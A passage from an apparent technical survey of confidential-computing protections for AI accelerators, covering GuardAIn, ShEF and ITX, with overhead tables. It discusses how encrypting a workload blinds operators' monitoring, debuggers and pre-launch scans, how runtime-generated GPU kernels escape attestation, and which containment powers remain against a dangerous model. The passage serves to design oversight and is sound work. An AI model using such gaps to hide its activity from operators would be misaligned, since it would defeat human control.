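The accelerator has to block the host before decrypting anything, or the host could read the decrypted model. The check in step 3 catches commands that the host adds to an approved job. Suppose the approved job copies in two matrices, multiplies them and copies out the answer. A hostile host might add a command that copies some of the model's weights into the answer. GuardAIn would detect the extra command and would not run the job.

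The cost depends on how much computing the model does for each piece of encrypted data:

| Test | Extra time with GuardAIn |
|---|---|
| Running GPT-Neo (125 million parameters), 50-token input | 16.03% |
| Running GPT-Neo, 2,000-token input | 0.91% |
| Running most Llama models tested (7 to 13 billion parameters) | Usually below 0.1% |
| Training NanoGPT (162 million parameters) | 0.16% |
| Loading GPT-Neo | 50–71% |

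A token is a word or part of a word. The large loading figure amounts to only about 0.17 seconds for this small model, and a service normally loads a model once and uses it many times. Loading a larger model can take much longer. Removing the host's access to Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter version took about 7 seconds with 4 KB pages. With 1 GB pages, removing access takes about 15 microseconds per page, so a model of about 14 GB, which fills 14 pages, would take only about 0.2 milliseconds.

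These results suggest that encryption doesn't have to slow a language model much, but GuardAIn supports only one tenant and was built for models that fit on a single accelerator. Splitting a model across several accelerators would require encrypting the large amounts of data they exchange, which Dhar and colleagues expect to need dedicated hardware. Their percentages therefore don't show GuardAIn's overhead on a large AI cluster.

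#### ShEF

*ShEF* (Zhao, Gao and Kozyrakis, 2021) protects a customer's FPGA circuit even if the cloud operator's shell is malicious. It places a component called the Shield between the circuit and the shell. The Shield encrypts sensitive data before it reaches the shell and checks returning data for tampering. The customer has to trust the FPGA's manufacturer, the circuit's developer and the tools that compile the circuit.

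ShEF's overhead depends on which protections the developer chooses. For example, an AI circuit that reads its weights in large blocks can use large encryption blocks and skip the high-overhead protection against an attacker who replaces new data with old. Zhao and colleagues tested five designs on Amazon's F1 service to measure the benefit of such choices.

Zhao and colleagues leave attacks on the cloud provider out of their threat model because the shell already protects the provider from malicious users. The shell can therefore be part of the provider's trusted computing base but not the customer's.

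| System | What the workload's owner must trust | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| ITX | The IPU, its security and control chips, the links between them, and the compiler | Less than 5% more time in training |
| Ascend-CC and GuardAIn | The accelerator and its firmware | 0.03–0.91% more time with 2,000-token inputs in the two models reported for both versions |
| ShEF | The FPGA, its manufacturer, the circuit's developer and the design tools | Varies with the protections chosen |

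### What encryption hides from the operator

A workload that its operator can't read is harder to inspect for signs of an attack. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design in which the model's owner wants to hide the weights, the user wants to hide the questions and answers, and the cloud provider wants to assure them that it can't read any of this. The design runs the model in a protected environment whose memory even the operating system can't access. It also turns off debugging features there, including breakpoints, execution traces and performance counters.

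An operator worried about a hostile workload would find many of those features useful. GuardAIn likewise blocks commands that inspect memory or measure performance. A program such as Argus, which looks for suspicious activity in host memory, couldn't read memory protected this way.

The operator keeps more of its power to confine the workload than of its power to inspect it:

| Operator's action | Possible with an encrypted workload? |
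|---|---|
| Cut the power or reset the device | Yes |
| Limit the server's power, memory or network connections | Yes, from outside the protected environment |
| Block DMA to forbidden host addresses | Yes |
| Read prompts, answers or weights | No |
| Use debuggers or performance counters inside the protected environment | No |
| Examine code before it runs | Only if its owner discloses it |

Most barriers that protect hardware control don't need to read the workload's data. For instance, an IOMMU checks the address of a memory request, and a bus firewall on an FPGA checks the request's timing and format. Both work just as well when the data is encrypted.

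Dhar and colleagues describe ShEF as using encrypted bitstreams. An operator who receives only an encrypted bitstream can't scan it before launch for circuits that might disturb the power supply. To allow that scan, the customer would have to disclose the design to the operator or to a reviewer both sides trust.

#### Stopping a workload and finding out what it did

None of these designs prevents the operator from stopping a workload. The host can end an ITX job at any time. Zhao and colleagues exclude denial of service because a cloud provider can cut the FPGA's power, and GuardAIn excludes it too.

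ITX makes a workload harder to investigate after it ends, because the IPU then wipes its memory and disables the keys. This protects the customer's secrets but also destroys evidence of what the job was doing. An operator who stopped a suspicious job might never learn whether it had found a flaw in the accelerator. Records kept outside the chip, such as network logs and power readings, would therefore matter more.

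Cloud staff can normally shut down, copy or reconfigure customers' machines through the provider's control plane. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that providers could restrict this access for greater confidentiality. A provider that also wanted to contain a dangerous model should restrict copying and reconfiguration but keep a reliable way to shut the machine down.

#### Checking the code instead of the data

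The paper's most useful answer to this tension is to make the code public to all parties while keeping the data secret. In its reference design, the program inside the protected environment loads and runs a model but contains no secrets of its own. The model's owner and the cloud provider can audit the program, and so can the user if it is open source. Attestation then shows that the server started the version they audited. One loader can serve many models, so the parties don't need to repeat the audit for each new set of weights.

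An operator could use the same method to limit a workload, for example by agreeing to host only a loader that launches approved GPU kernels or one with a built-in monitor. Similarly, GuardAIn lets a model's owner add a rule that rejects requests past a set limit, and attestation can confirm that the rule is present without exposing anyone's data.

Attestation works best when the workload is fixed. ITX compiles the whole job before running it, and GuardAIn checks a fixed list of programs. If an AI agent writes a new GPU kernel while it runs, an attestation report on the loader doesn't identify that kernel or show that it is safe. The loader would have to check or confine the new code itself, and the parties would have to trust it to do so.

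The conflict is greatest for models with dangerous capabilities. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite recommendations from the research organisation RAND for protecting such models' weights against the most capable attackers. In some cases, even the company that trained a model might have no direct access to its weights. The recommendations also require code in the protected environment to be specified in advance, audited and signed, which would rule out running unreviewed GPU kernels there.

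For especially risky models, the paper also suggests keeping the server that holds the decryption key offline until someone needs to load the model. This gives the model's owner another control, because nobody can start a new copy from encrypted weights without the key. Keeping the server offline wouldn't stop a copy that was already running, since its weights are already decrypted, so the operator would still need to be able to cut the power.
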